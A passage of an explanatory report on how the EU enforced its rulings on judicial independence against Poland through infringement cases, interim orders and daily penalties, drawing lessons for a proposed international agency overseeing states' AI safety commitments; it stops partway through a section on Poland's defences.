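# Enforcing member states' commitments in court: infringement cases, daily penalties and what they imply for an AI agency

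## The European Union's courts and the dispute over Poland's judges

The European Union is a group of 27 states that make some of their laws together and accept a common court's rulings on what those laws mean. If a member state breaks EU law, the European Commission, the Union's executive, can bring a lawsuit called an infringement case before the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the Union's highest court. From 2015, a new Polish government took control of the country's courts, one institution after another, and the Commission responded with a series of infringement cases that continued after that government left office.

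On 27 October 2021, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice, Lars Bay Larsen, ordered Poland to pay the Commission one million euros a day, the best-known step in the dispute over its judges. He did so after finding that Poland had not complied with an interim order his predecessor had issued on 14 July. Such an order binds a state until the final judgment. This one required Poland to suspend parts of a law on judges, including the powers of the Disciplinary Chamber, a section of Poland's Supreme Court that could lift judges' immunity from prosecution. The daily penalty would run until Poland complied or the Court gave its final judgment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Order of the Vice-President of the Court in Case C-204/21 R* (2021).

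The chamber's spokesman replied that nothing would change until parliament changed the law, according to Notes from Poland (2021), an English-language news site. The site also reported that a deputy justice minister, Sebastian Kaleta, accused the Court of acting outside its powers. By then Poland was already incurring a penalty of 500,000 euros a day under another of the Court's orders, over a coal mine on the Czech border, and the government had so far insisted that it would neither close the mine nor pay. The Court could impose more penalties, but that left the question of what it could do if the government ignored those too.

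### The Commission, the two courts and primacy

The Commission is responsible for checking whether member states apply EU law. *Enforcement of EU law*, a summary on the Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, calls it by its customary title, "guardian of the EU treaties". The Commission gathers information, warns a state it believes is in breach, and sues if the warnings fail. Citizens can complain to it but cannot force it to act. One member state may also sue another, though few do.

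The Court of Justice has 27 judges, one from each member state. Each government nominates its own judge, a committee examines the candidates, and all the governments together appoint them for renewable six-year terms, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the Court of Justice*. The Vice-President, whom the judges elect from among themselves, normally decides alone on requests for interim orders, which is why a single judge set Poland's penalty. Below this court sits the General Court, with 54 judges. A state that objects to a Commission decision generally goes there first, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*, and an appeal to the Court of Justice can raise only points of law. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is outside the EU, but it also ruled on Poland's courts during these years.

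The Court of Justice owes much of its authority to the principle of primacy, which it established in Costa v ENEL on 15 July 1964. Under this principle, a judge who finds that a national law conflicts with EU law must apply EU law. *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) places the doctrine in the EU legal order's "most fundamental constitutional core". According to EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*, the Court reasoned that an ordinary treaty binds states towards one another and leaves their internal law alone. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the Union's forerunner, instead created a legal system that forms part of each member's own, and the members limited their sovereignty by joining. If a state could then override the common rules with a national law, it would undermine the Community's legal basis.

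*Costa and the Primacy of Union Law* notes that the treaties still do not mention primacy. The member states only recalled the principle in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty. National constitutional courts have long had reservations about it, but *Rebellion of Constitutional Courts and the Normative Character of European Union Law* observes that until recently few had refused to apply an EU rule or a ruling from the EU court in Luxembourg. Germany's constitutional court did so in May 2020, in a case about the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Commission's president responded in *Statement by President von der Leyen*: "The final word on EU law is always spoken in Luxembourg. Nowhere else."

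### A union without police

The EU relies on its member states for the use of force. It has no police who could enter a ministry in Warsaw and no bailiffs who could seize a government's property. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires it to respect the functions of the state, including maintaining law and order.

The European Union enforces its law mostly through national courts. Suppose customs officers hold back a trader's goods under a national rule that breaks EU law, and the trader sues in a local court. If the judge is unsure what EU law requires, she can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer binds her. She then disregards the national rule and rules for the trader. The Court of Justice doesn't have to send anyone to enforce the ruling, because the customs office obeys its own country's courts. If it didn't, it would be defying a Polish or Spanish judge and would face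 the consequences at home.

Koen Lenaerts, the President of the Court of Justice, calls enforcement of EU law "largely decentralised" for this reason. *In Courts We Trust* (Lenaerts, 2026), a speech to Europe's judicial councils, describes national courts as the Union's courts of general jurisdiction. The political scientist William Phelan adds a less familiar reason. The Court forbade member states to retaliate against one another for breaches of EU law, which removed the usual remedy between states, and Phelan argues that this empowered national courts to enforce EU law.

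The Court's work has since shifted further from infringement cases towards questions from national courts. Hofmann (2026), in *What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?*, counted the Court's judgments by type and found that those in infringement cases had fallen back to levels last seen in the 1980s, when the Union was much smaller, while answers to national courts had climbed to roughly 370 a year. These answers are not guaranteed to take effect. According to *What Happens After the Court of Justice Has Given Its Ruling?*, an article about border controls, the outcome depends on whether litigants go back to court, whether national judges are receptive, and whether the Commission is willing to pursue the matter.

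For decades the system worked well enough that Brady (2014), in a guide to the Court for a London think tank, wrote that 28 countries faithfully applied its rulings. The system rested on the assumption, which Lenaerts now states openly, that national governments would never threaten the independence of their own judges. If a government decides which judges sit and punishes those who rule against it, the Union loses the people who carry out its law in that country. This process, known as judicial capture, took a little over four years in Poland.

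### How the government took control of Poland's courts

The national-conservative party Law and Justice won the parliamentary election of October 2015. It began with the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down Polish laws. The outgoing parliament had just elected five new judges to it, two of them for seats that would fall vacant only after the new parliament had met. The president, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament then elected five judges of its own, three of them to seats that others already lawfully held. A year later the Tribunal had a new president, whose appointment was also irregular. The Court of Justice eventually held that the appointments of the three judges and the president had broken fundamental rules of Polish procedure, and that the Tribunal was therefore no independent and impartial court in the sense of EU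 law. It said so on 18 December 2025, as von der Leyen's

Commission had asked it to, ten years after the first of the appointments. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, notes that at the beginning of 2026 the Tribunal was still largely as Law and Justice had shaped it.

In December 2017 parliament changed the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for judicial posts to the president. The government's allies controlled the Tribunal, so no Polish court was likely to strike down the new law. Judges had until then elected 15 of the Council's 25 members from among themselves. The law gave that choice to the lower house of parliament and ended the sitting members' terms early. Together with the seats they already held or filled, this gave politicians control of 23 of the 25 seats.

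A second law of the same month lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. It applied to judges already serving, so 27 of the 72 faced removal unless the president agreed to keep them. The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice issued an interim order in October 2018. The Polish government complied, restoring the judges to their posts by the end of that year.

The government did not back down over the Disciplinary Chamber, which the same law had created. The chamber could authorise the prosecution and detention of judges, and it ruled on the employment and compulsory retirement of Supreme Court judges. The reshaped Council had selected its members. Judges in an older chamber of the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether such a body could count as a court. On 19 November 2019 the Court of Justice held that a court lacks independence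 if the way it was created, its characteristics and the appointment of its members give people legitimate doubts about outside influence on it. On 5 December the Polish judges applied this test and concluded that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court under EU or Polish law.

Parliament's lower house passed a new law fifteen days later. It came into force on 14 February 2020, and critics named it the "muzzle law". The full text of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court* (2021) lists the provisions that the Commission attacked:

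- Polish courts could no longer review whether another court or judge met the EU's requirements of independence.
- Complaints about a judge's lack of independence went exclusively to another new chamber of the Supreme Court, the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber.
- A judge who examined such a question anyway could face a disciplinary charge.
- Judges had to disclose personal information, including their memberships of associations, which the Commission considered a breach of their privacy.

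The law therefore penalised what the Supreme Court's judges had done on 5 December. It also weakened the mechanism on which EU law depends, because a Polish judge who followed the Court of Justice on this point now risked her career. *One million euro a day penalty for Poland*, by the campaign group Wolne Sądy, names two judges, Tuleya and Juszczyszyn, who were still unable to hear cases in October 2021. The Court of Justice ruled against the law on 5 June 2023, as ANSA reported in *Polish justice reform of 2019 infringes EU law* (2023).

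### The government's reasons

Law and Justice described all this as overdue reform. It argued that Polish courts were slow, that judges formed a closed corporation that chose its own members and shielded them from punishment, and that Poland had never properly vetted judges who had served the communist regime. It said that giving parliament a say over the Council would make the judiciary answerable to voters, and pointed out that politicians also help to choose judges in Spain and Germany. It defended the 2019 law on grounds of legal certainty, arguing that nobody could rely on a judgment if any judge could declare that another was not a judge. Above all, it held that the organisation of courts was a matter for each state. Notes from Poland reported that Beata Szydło, prime minister until late 2017, repeated this point after the October 2021 order, saying that Poland had the right to shape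 its legal system independently.

Some of these arguments had force. Complaints about delay were common well beyond the party's own voters, and parliament does elect the members of Spain's judicial council. The previous majority had also overreached in 2015 by electing two judges too early. Critics answered that few judges from the communist period remained on the bench by 2017, and that a disciplinary chamber staffed through a politicised Council does not speed up civil trials. The comparison with Spain also overlooks the Court of Justice's test, which considers the combined effect of a body's origin, powers and appointments, so a parliament's vote on council members can be harmless in one country and part of a takeover in another. The argument from legal certainty is the hardest to dismiss, because doubts about one judge's appointment do spread to every judgment she has signed. But the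 government had created those doubts, and its remedy was to reserve them for the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber, whose own judges had come through the new Council.

### Why Poland's membership left so little leverage

The EU has strong leverage over a country before it joins, because candidates must show that they have stable democratic institutions and the rule of law, and any existing member can veto their entry. Poland met these conditions and joined in 2004. The Court has held that a state may not treat the Union's values as an entrance requirement which it can "disregard after its accession", a passage quoted by Lenaerts (2026) in *Landmark Decisions of the Court of Justice*. But the other members cannot expel a state once it has joined. They can suspend its voting rights under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, but only after all of them except the accused have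 agreed that it is in serious and persistent breach of those values. The Commission opened that procedure against Poland in December 2017, and Hungary, whose government was in a similar dispute, promised to block it. Poland thus became a defiant member, one that stays in an organisation and openly refuses to carry out its rulings, and the Commission was left with court action and financial pressure.

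An AI agency, an international body that holds states to agreed limits or safety rules on advanced artificial intelligence, would face the same problem. No such agency exists. Proposals for one are often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and they tend to give more thought to detecting a breach than to what happens if a member admits the breach and continues it. Poland's case is useful to people designing such an agency because the Court of Justice started with two advantages that a new agency would probably lack. National judges had a duty to apply its rulings over their own country's laws, and Poland expected large payments from the EU budget. An agency's rules would also reach into matters that governments regard as national security, which the EU treaty leaves to each member state.

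## The infringement case from first letter to judgment

Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Commission must write to a government twice before it can sue. The first letter, a letter of formal notice, describes the suspected breach and asks for a reply by a certain date. If the reply doesn't satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion, which explains in full why it believes the state is breaking EU law and sets a deadline for ending the breach. Once that deadline has passed, the Commission may refer the case to the Court of Justice. The letters let a government back down quietly, and according to the European Commission's *Enforcing EU law for a Europe that delivers* (2022), states settle over 90% of cases before referral.

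Poland did not settle the case over the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges, C-619/18, which went through every stage in less than a year. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Poland (Independence of the Supreme Court)* (2019) gives the dates. The law took effect on 3 April 2018, and the first judges were due to leave on 4 July. The Commission sent its letter of formal notice on 2 July. Poland denied any breach on 2 August, and on 14 August the Commission issued a reasoned opinion with a one-month deadline. Poland denied the breach again on 14 September. On 2 October the Commission sued and asked for an interim order. The Court's President agreed to an expedited procedure, which moves a case ahead of others and shortens the written arguments. After a hearing in February 2019 and an opinion in April from an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court,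 fifteen judges ruled against Poland on 24 June.

By then Poland had repealed the law and put the judges back, and it argued that nothing was left to decide. The Court disagreed because it looks at the situation on the day the deadline in the reasoned opinion expires and ignores later changes, a rule it had applied to Hungary in 2012. A government therefore can't escape a judgment by amending its law while the case is under way. The Commission had still wanted a ruling, telling the Court that it wasn't certain the repeal had removed every breach and that judicial independence was important enough to settle the point (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish legislation concerning the lowering of the retirement age of judges*, 2019).

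The judgment only declares that the state has broken EU law. According to the European Commission's (2023) note for complainants, the Court of Justice cannot at this stage annul the national law, make an authority deal with someone's request, or order the state to pay damages to a victim. The state must choose the steps needed to comply and take them without delay. If it does nothing, the law remains in the statute book. National judges should then refuse to apply it, but several of the Polish laws were aimed at the judges who would have to do that.

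### A second case before any money

A government that loses a case under Article 258 does not yet owe a penalty. If the Commission thinks the government has not complied with the judgment, it can open a second case under Article 260(2). It sends another letter of formal notice but, since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, no longer needs to issue a second reasoned opinion. It can then ask the Court to impose a lump sum, a daily penalty, or both. The government has another chance to comply at each step, so one that is willing to lose both cases can delay payment for years.

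In July 2021 the Court of Justice ruled against Poland's disciplinary system for judges. In September the Commission took the first step toward a second case by sending a letter under Article 260(2), because Poland had not fully complied, according to the European Commission (2021). It also asked the Court for a daily penalty over Poland's failure to obey the interim order of 14 July. The Court imposed a penalty of one million euros a day within two months, while the second case never reached a judgment.

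Much EU law takes the form of directives, which set a result that each state must write into its own law by a deadline. If a state fails to notify the Commission that it has done so, Article 260(3) lets the Commission request a financial sanction in the first case, and the Court can impose one in its first judgment, up to the amount requested. The Commission opens these cases automatically and, by its 2022 account, requests a sanction every time. It reports that the number it has to take to court has more than halved since the Lisbon Treaty, though the number it opens remains high. Article 260(3) applies only to this kind of breach, so it did not help with Poland's judges, because the duty to keep courts independent comes from the treaty rather than a directive.

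### When one state sues another

A member state that wants to sue another under Article 259 must first take its complaint to the Commission, which hears both governments and has three months to give a reasoned opinion. The state may then sue even if the Commission disagrees with it or has given no opinion.

The Court of Justice has decided only about half a dozen infringement cases brought by one member state against another since the 1950s, probably because governments need each other's votes and have breaches of their own to worry about. The Czech Republic sued Poland in 2021 over a coal mine near their border, then withdrew the case in February 2022 after the two governments settled. No state sued over Poland's judges, although the Dutch parliament urged its government to do so in December 2020. The Netherlands instead joined Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Sweden in supporting the Commission's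 case against Poland's disciplinary system for judges (Court of Justice of the European Union, *European Commission v Republic of Poland*, 2021). Hungary had intervened on Poland's side in the earlier case over the retirement of Polish judges.

### How the Court came to judge national courts

The Commission had to identify an EU rule that Poland had broken, and for some time it was unclear which one it could use. The treaties leave the organisation of courts to the member states. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent tribunal, but it binds states only when they are implementing EU law, and a Polish law on when judges retire does not obviously do that.

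The early cases relied on employment law. In 2012 the Commission challenged Hungary's forced retirement of judges as age discrimination. In 2017 it opened a case over a Polish law that lowered the retirement age of ordinary court judges to 60 for women and 65 for men, according to Agence Europe's *Polish law lowering retirement age of judges infringes EU law, Court confirms*. EUbusiness reported that part of this case rested on EU rules against sex discrimination. These claims were sound but did not address the main worry, because a government could have complied by giving men and women the same retirement age and still removed the judges it disliked.

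The better rule came from a dispute over pay in Portugal. In 2014, under an EU financial assistance programme, Portugal cut public salaries above 1,500 euros a month by between 3.5% and 10%. A judges' union sued on behalf of the members of the Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, arguing that the cut undermined their independence. Portugal's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law forbade the cut.

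The union lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses* (2018) found that the cuts were limited and temporary, and that they also applied to ministers, members of parliament and other public employees. *Judicial serendipity* (2018), a case note by two legal scholars, observes that this outcome was easy to predict. The reasoning that led to it was not. It runs as follows:

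1. Article 19(1) of the Treaty on European Union obliges states to make sure that people can get effective legal protection "in the fields covered by Union law".
2. That wording refers to fields of law. It applies whether or not the state was implementing EU law in the dispute at hand, so the Charter's limit does not matter.
3. The Court of Auditors can rule on how Portugal uses EU money, so questions of EU law may come before it.
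4. A court that may have to decide such questions must offer effective protection, and it can't do that unless it is independent.
5. Portugal must therefore keep that court independent.

Almost any ordinary court may have to decide a point of EU law, so the same duty covers nearly the whole judiciary of every member state. Pech and Platon (2018), in *Rule of Law backsliding in the EU*, called the judgment arguably the most important on the rule of law in the EU since *Les Verts*, a 1986 ruling. They compared it to *Gitlow*, the US Supreme Court case that began the gradual application of federal rights to the American states. Lenaerts, who presided over the case, now ranks it with *Costa v ENEL*. He stresses that Article 19(1) protects a court's independence at all times, not only when a litigant relies on an EU right.

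Poland contested this reading in the retirement case, arguing that the EU had no power over national justice systems and that the Portuguese ruling applied only because EU lending had prompted the pay cuts. The Court replied that the lending had played no part in its reasoning on this point. It held that states keep the power to organise their courts but must respect their EU obligations when they use it.

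Poland then defended the law on its merits. It said the law brought judges into line with the general retirement age and improved the age balance among senior judges. It added that 17 of the 27 judges affected had taken office between 1990 and 2002, when the limit was also 65, so they had lost nothing they had been promised. The Court doubted that these were the real aims. The law removed almost a third of the Supreme Court at once, including its First President, whose six-year term the constitution guaranteed. The president of the republic could also let individual judges stay on without published criteria and without giving reasons, and no court could review his choice.

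Poland's objection to the Court's jurisdiction was stronger than its defence of the law. The Court had derived the power to examine any national court from one general sentence, and no government had explicitly voted for that power. But the states did agree to the sentence, and a guarantee of legal protection is worth little if the judges who provide it answer to the government. The Portuguese judges lost their case, which also shows that the standard leaves room for ordinary reforms. Lenaerts acknowledges the difficulty when he describes newer cases as a choice between reading the rule so broadly that national differences disappear and reading it so narrowly that it loses its substance.

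### Five cases against Poland

The Commission brought five infringement cases over Poland's judges between 2018 and 2023. eucrim's *Commission Launches Another Infringement Procedure Against Poland* reports that the earliest was opened on 29 July 2017. The table gives the main dates, with durations rounded to the nearest month.

| Case | What it covered | First letter | Action | Judgment | Letter to judgment | How long the contested measure had stood |
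|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-192/18 | Retirement ages in the ordinary courts, and the justice minister's power to let judges stay on | 29 July 2017 | 15 March 2018 | 5 November 2019 | 27 months | 28 months from adoption |
| C-619/18 | Retirement age of Supreme Court judges | 2 July 2018 | 2 October 2018 | 24 June 2019 | 12 months | 9 months, until repeal |
| C-791/19 | Disciplinary system for judges, including the Disciplinary Chamber | 3 April 2019 | 25 October 2019 | 15 July 2021 | 27 months | 39 months |
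| C-204/21 | The "muzzle law" of December 2019 | 29 April 2020 | 1 April 2021 | 5 June 2023 | 37 months | 40 months, with changes in July 2022 |
| C-448/23 | The Constitutional Tribunal's rulings against EU law in 2021, and its irregular appointments | 22 December 2021 | 17 July 2023 | 18 December 2025 | 48 months | 50 months from the later ruling |

The Court of Justice accounts for much of the time. It decided the expedited case in nine months and the others in 20 to 29 months. The Commission also asked for an expedited procedure in C-791/19, arguing that the breaches were systemic and that doubts about them needed to be resolved quickly, but the Court's President refused.

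The Commission was slow as well. The law that created the Disciplinary Chamber took effect on 3 April 2018, and the Commission sent its first letter about the disciplinary system exactly a year later. In the Constitutional Tribunal case, it took almost 19 months to go from the first letter to the lawsuit. It also took nearly three months to lodge C-192/18 after announcing the referral on 20 December 2017.

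The Court upheld every complaint in C-791/19, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The disciplinary regime for judges in Poland is not compatible with EU* (2021). Poland could discipline a judge for the content of her rulings or for referring a question to the Court. The Disciplinary Chamber consisted only of newly appointed judges, who had very high pay and unusual autonomy. The Court also gave weight to doubts about the independence of the National Council of the Judiciary, which had chosen these judges.

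That last finding points to a gap in the Commission's choice of cases. None of the five challenged the December 2017 law on the Council as a breach in its own right, although the government's allies were using the Council to fill the courts. The Commission objected to the new judges' powers over their colleagues while the Council kept proposing more new judges.

### Hungary's retired judges

Hungary had already shown that losing in court might do a government little harm. At the start of 2012 it cut the compulsory retirement age for judges, prosecutors and notaries from 70 to 62. The change removed well over 200 judges and prosecutors, many of them senior, within a year. The Commission sent its first letter that January, and on 6 November the Court of Justice ruled in case C-286/12 that such an abrupt change was unjustified age discrimination. The procedure took about ten months, less than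 any of the later Polish cases.

By the time Hungary complied, the government had filled many of the vacancies. A 2013 law set the retirement age at 65, phased in over about ten years, and let the affected judges choose between returning to the bench and taking compensation. Those who had headed a court could return to that post only if it was vacant. Many judges chose compensation. The Commission accepted the arrangement and closed the case in November 2013 without asking for a penalty.

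The legal basis helps to explain this result. If the wrong is discrimination against individuals, a state can repair it by compensating them, whoever runs the courts afterwards. The Commission had also not asked for an interim order, so nothing stopped the government from appointing successors while the case was pending.

In October 2018, the Commission asked the Court to forbid Poland from appointing replacements for its Supreme Court judges or choosing a new First President. The Court's Vice-President provisionally granted the request on 19 October. On 21 November, the Polish parliament passed a law repealing the disputed rules, and the judges kept their posts. The repeal took effect almost six months before the judgment, so the interim order is the more likely cause. In its 2022 account of a case that closely matches this one, the Commission doesn't name the state and credits the repeal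 to the Court's finding of a breach.

### The Commission's freedom not to sue

All of this depends on the Commission deciding to act. According to its own note to complainants, it may decline to open a case even when it believes a state has broken the law.

In *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2023), the political scientists R. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone found that between 2004 and 2018 the number of infringement cases the Commission opened fell by about two-thirds, and the number it referred to the Court by almost nine-tenths. They call this forbearance, meaning deliberate under-enforcement. Drawing partly on interviews with Commission officials, they argue that the Commission's leaders came to fear that lawsuits would lose them governments' support for new legislation, and therefore took control of enforcement away from the officials who had handled it and put more weight on informal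 dialogue.

The Commission gives different reasons. It says that since 2017 it has concentrated on breaches that affect many people, and that one case now covers dozens of illegal landfills where it would once have opened a case for each. It receives about 4,000 complaints a year and sends most individual grievances back to national courts, which can award damages. It also uses an informal procedure called EU Pilot to settle technical disputes before sending any letter. In 2021 it had used EU Pilot before 33 of the 302 cases it opened on its own initiative or after a complaint, and it resolved over 80% of the Pilot files. States have also got better at meeting deadlines for directives, which would reduce the number of cases whatever the Commission's attitude.

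These reasons account for part of the decline. Fewer, larger cases can achieve as much as many small ones, so the drop in case numbers overstates the retreat. But efficiency doesn't explain why the Commission would hold back on large political breaches, where Kelemen and Pavone's account fits best. The Commission's stated policy gives priority to breaches that weaken national courts, because it refers complainants to those courts, and that only works if the courts are independent. By that standard, the capture of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal should have been a top priority. The Commission instead tried dialogue with the government from January 2016 and didn't send its first infringement letter about the Tribunal until December 2021.

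The cases it does open can also stay open for a long time. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, concluded in its special report 28/2024 that the Commission had improved its management of infringement cases but still took too long to close them. The Commission can be slow to open cases too. On 19 November 2026 it closed 55 cases in which states had fixed the problem, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), and opened new ones. Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland received letters of formal notice because they had not fully designated and notified the authorities that are to enforce the EU's regulation on deforestation. The deadline had been 30 December 2023, almost three years earlier. The EU had postponed the regulation's main obligations in the meantime, which may partly explain the delay, but the missing designations were easy to spot.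 The four governments had two months to reply.

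## Interim orders and the daily penalty for ignoring them

A disputed law stays in force while an infringement case runs, and the cases over Poland's judges spent up to 29 months in court. Article 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the Court of Justice act sooner by ordering any interim measures it considers necessary in a case before it. The Commission, or a state that has sued another, can ask for an interim order when it files the lawsuit or later.

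### Three tests

An applicant for an interim order must pass all three tests set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court of 14 July 2021* (2021), on Poland's "muzzle law".

The applicant needs an arguable (prima facie) case, meaning that at least one of its arguments raises a difficult legal question, or a serious disagreement, whose answer isn't immediately obvious. It doesn't have to show that it will probably win.

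The matter must also be urgent, meaning that waiting for the final judgment would cause serious and irreparable damage. The damage must be probable but need not be certain. To assess this, the judge assumes that the complaints might succeed and asks what harm refusing the interim order would then do.

Finally, the judge weighs the interests on each side by comparing two possible mistakes. She considers whether repealing the law could undo its effects if she refuses the order and the applicant later wins, and how far suspending the law would have obstructed its aims if she grants the order and the applicant later loses.

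These tests favour the Commission in disputes about courts. Almost any serious complaint about judicial independence is arguable. The Court has held that doubts about a supreme court's independence, if they last until judgment, can in themselves seriously and irreparably damage the EU's legal order, so the complaint largely establishes urgency. A government will also struggle to show that suspending a new disciplinary body for a year or two does it much harm.

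### A penalty the treaty does not mention

The Court established its power to add a daily penalty to an interim order in a dispute over Białowieża, one of the best-preserved natural forests in Europe. In March 2016 Poland's environment minister allowed more logging there to fight an outbreak of spruce bark beetle. The following year foresters began removing dead and infested trees across about 34,000 of the protected site's 63,000 hectares. The Commission sued on 20 July 2017 (case C-441/17) and asked for an order to stop the work. The Court's Vice-President granted one a week later, before Poland had replied.

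Both sides relied on scientific studies. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 November 2017* (2017), the judges declined to choose between them, because interim proceedings are not meant to settle complicated facts. They compared the risks instead. Felling centuries-old trees could not be undone, whereas Poland had not explained what serious harm the beetle would do in the few months before judgment.

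Logging had continued after the Vice-President's order. Poland claimed that it was necessary for public safety, according to *Winter Is Coming. The Polish Woodworm Games*, a scholarly comment on the case. The order allowed felling for that reason, but the Commission had satellite images of logging in places where it saw no danger to the public. It proposed a daily penalty at a hearing on 11 September and filed a written request two days later. At Poland's request, the matter went to the Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges.

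Poland argued that the judges had no power to impose a penalty at this stage. Article 260, the treaty's provision on financial sanctions against states, requires a judgment first. On Poland's reading, the Commission would have had to win one infringement case about the ignored order and then bring a second before it could ask for money. Article 279 says nothing about penalties. The Court reasoned as follows:

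1. Interim proceedings exist to make sure that the final judgment has its full effect.
2. Article 279 therefore gives the Court broad discretion over the measures it needs, including supporting measures that no party has requested.
3. The Court must be able to secure compliance with its own interim orders, or they would not protect the final judgment.
4. The prospect of a daily penalty encourages a state to comply, so a penalty serves the purpose of Article 279 and falls within it.

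Poland also objected that interim measures must be provisional, while a payment is irreversible. The Court answered that "provisional" means only that the order must not prejudge the final judgment. Imposing a penalty for continued logging does not determine whether the logging broke EU law. The Court added that, in these circumstances, the penalty was not a punishment.

This argument rests entirely on purpose and is very broad, since almost any sanction that makes a state more likely to comply would pass the fourth step. The member states had also written a slow route to penalties into Article 260, and the Court added a faster one. A state could now owe money for ignoring an interim order even if it went on to win its case. But Poland's alternative was worse because it required two more lawsuits, which would have taken years. By then the interim order would have expired and the trees would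 have been gone. If the Court could enforce interim orders only after they had lapsed, a government could safely ignore them.

The order only threatened a penalty. Poland had 15 days to report what it had done. If the Commission then proved that logging was continuing, Poland would have to show that public safety required it. If Poland could not, the Court would charge it at least 100,000 euros a day, counted from the day it received the order. The Court never imposed the penalty. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2017), a forum for constitutional lawyers, described how the ruling had startled its readers.

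### The orders that protected Poland's judges

The Court issued its provisional order in the case over the retirement age of Supreme Court judges, C-619/18, 17 days after the Commission's request, again without hearing Poland first. It confirmed the order on 17 December 2018. The government had already started to reinstate the judges, so the Commission did not need to ask for a penalty. Poland had argued that other states had similar rules, but the Court held that this made no difference, and it gave the same answer when Poland repeated the argument in 2021.

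The Court's first order against the Disciplinary Chamber, on 8 April 2020 in case C-791/19, covered the chamber's power to hear disciplinary cases against judges. The Court reasoned that the mere prospect of facing a body that might not be independent could harm a judge's own independence. Poland later described the steps it took in response as similar to those it took in 2021, which left much to the chamber's own members. The Commission did not ask for a penalty.

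That decision left the Disciplinary Chamber able to go on lifting judges' immunity from prosecution, a power that the Commission challenged only in its next case. Between February 2020 and March 2021 the chamber received more than 40 applications to allow the prosecution or detention of judges. It granted more than 12, suspending those judges and cutting their pay by 25% to 50%. One application concerned the president of the Supreme Court's labour chamber, whose judges had ruled in December 2019 that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court.

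### The first penalty

In September 2021, at the Czech Republic's request, Poland became the first state to receive a daily penalty for ignoring an interim order. The Czech Republic had sued on 26 February over the Turów lignite mine, near its border, because Poland had extended the mine's licence by six years without an environmental impact assessment. On 21 May, in case C-121/21, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered an immediate halt to mining (*Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine*, 2021). Poland had warned that a halt would shut the neighbouring power plant for good. According to the Court's press release, as reproduced by IEU Monitoring, the Vice-President found that Poland had not substantiated this and that network operators could make up for the lost electricity.

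The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Polish officials had repeatedly said they would not comply, and mining continued. On 7 June the Czech government asked for a penalty of five million euros a day. On 20 September the Vice-President set it at 500,000 euros a day and rejected Poland's request to lift the original order, according to EU Reporter. The money was to go to the EU budget, so the Czech Republic would benefit only from the pressure the penalty put on Poland.

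### The order of 14 July 2021

The Commission's case against the muzzle law, C-204/21, reached the Court on 1 April 2021 together with a request for an interim order. On 14 July the Vice-President granted everything the Commission had asked for. Until the final judgment, Poland had to:

- stop the Disciplinary Chamber from ruling on judges' immunity, arrest and detention, and suspend the effects of the decisions it had already taken to allow prosecutions or arrests;
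- stop the chamber from ruling on the employment, social security and compulsory retirement of Supreme Court judges;
- refrain from giving any of these cases to another body that lacked independence;
- suspend the rules that made it a disciplinary offence for a judge to examine whether a court was independent, and those that forbade courts to examine it at all;
- suspend the exclusive power of the Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber over complaints about judges' independence;
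- tell the Commission within a month what it had done.

Poland objected that if the immunity decisions were suspended, some offences would become too old to prosecute and measures protecting victims of rape or domestic violence would lapse. The Vice-President ordered the suspension anyway. She applied the order to past decisions partly because, while the suspended judges were away, the only judges deciding cases would be those who had seen what happened to their colleagues.

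On the same day, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared that the EU court's interim measures on the judiciary were inconsistent with the Polish constitution. The European Commission replied that such orders bind every authority and court in a member state.

In response to the order, the First President of Poland's Supreme Court issued organisational measures, but the Disciplinary Chamber kept the cases it had received before 5 August. Its president and members decided whether to continue with those cases, and in several they held hearings or gave rulings. The chamber's president could still take urgent steps in the suspended areas, and the measures would expire by 15 November at the latest. The Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs Chamber could go on deciding pending complaints, and ordinary courts still had to send it new ones. Nobody acted to suspend the disciplinary offences or the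 ban on examining a court's independence. According to Wolne Sądy, the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, and the disciplinary officers kept applying the law.

The Commission asked for a penalty on 7 September. Poland asked the Court to cancel the July order because circumstances had changed, and the Vice-President refused on 6 October. Her successor imposed a penalty of one million euros a day on 27 October. The interim order came 104 days after the lawsuit was filed, the Commission asked for a penalty 55 days later, and the Court imposed it 50 days after that. The whole process took 209 days, or about seven months, while the judgment took 26 months. Two successive infringement cases would have taken far longer, but by October 2021 the muzzle law had already been in force for 20 months.

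### Why Poland's defences failed

Poland's main defence was that only its courts could comply. It argued that the order told it to stop applying certain provisions, which only judges and disciplinary officers apply. Parliament could pass and repeal laws but couldn't alter judgments, and the executive couldn't suspend a statute. The First President had therefore left each panel to decide whether to suspend its own cases.

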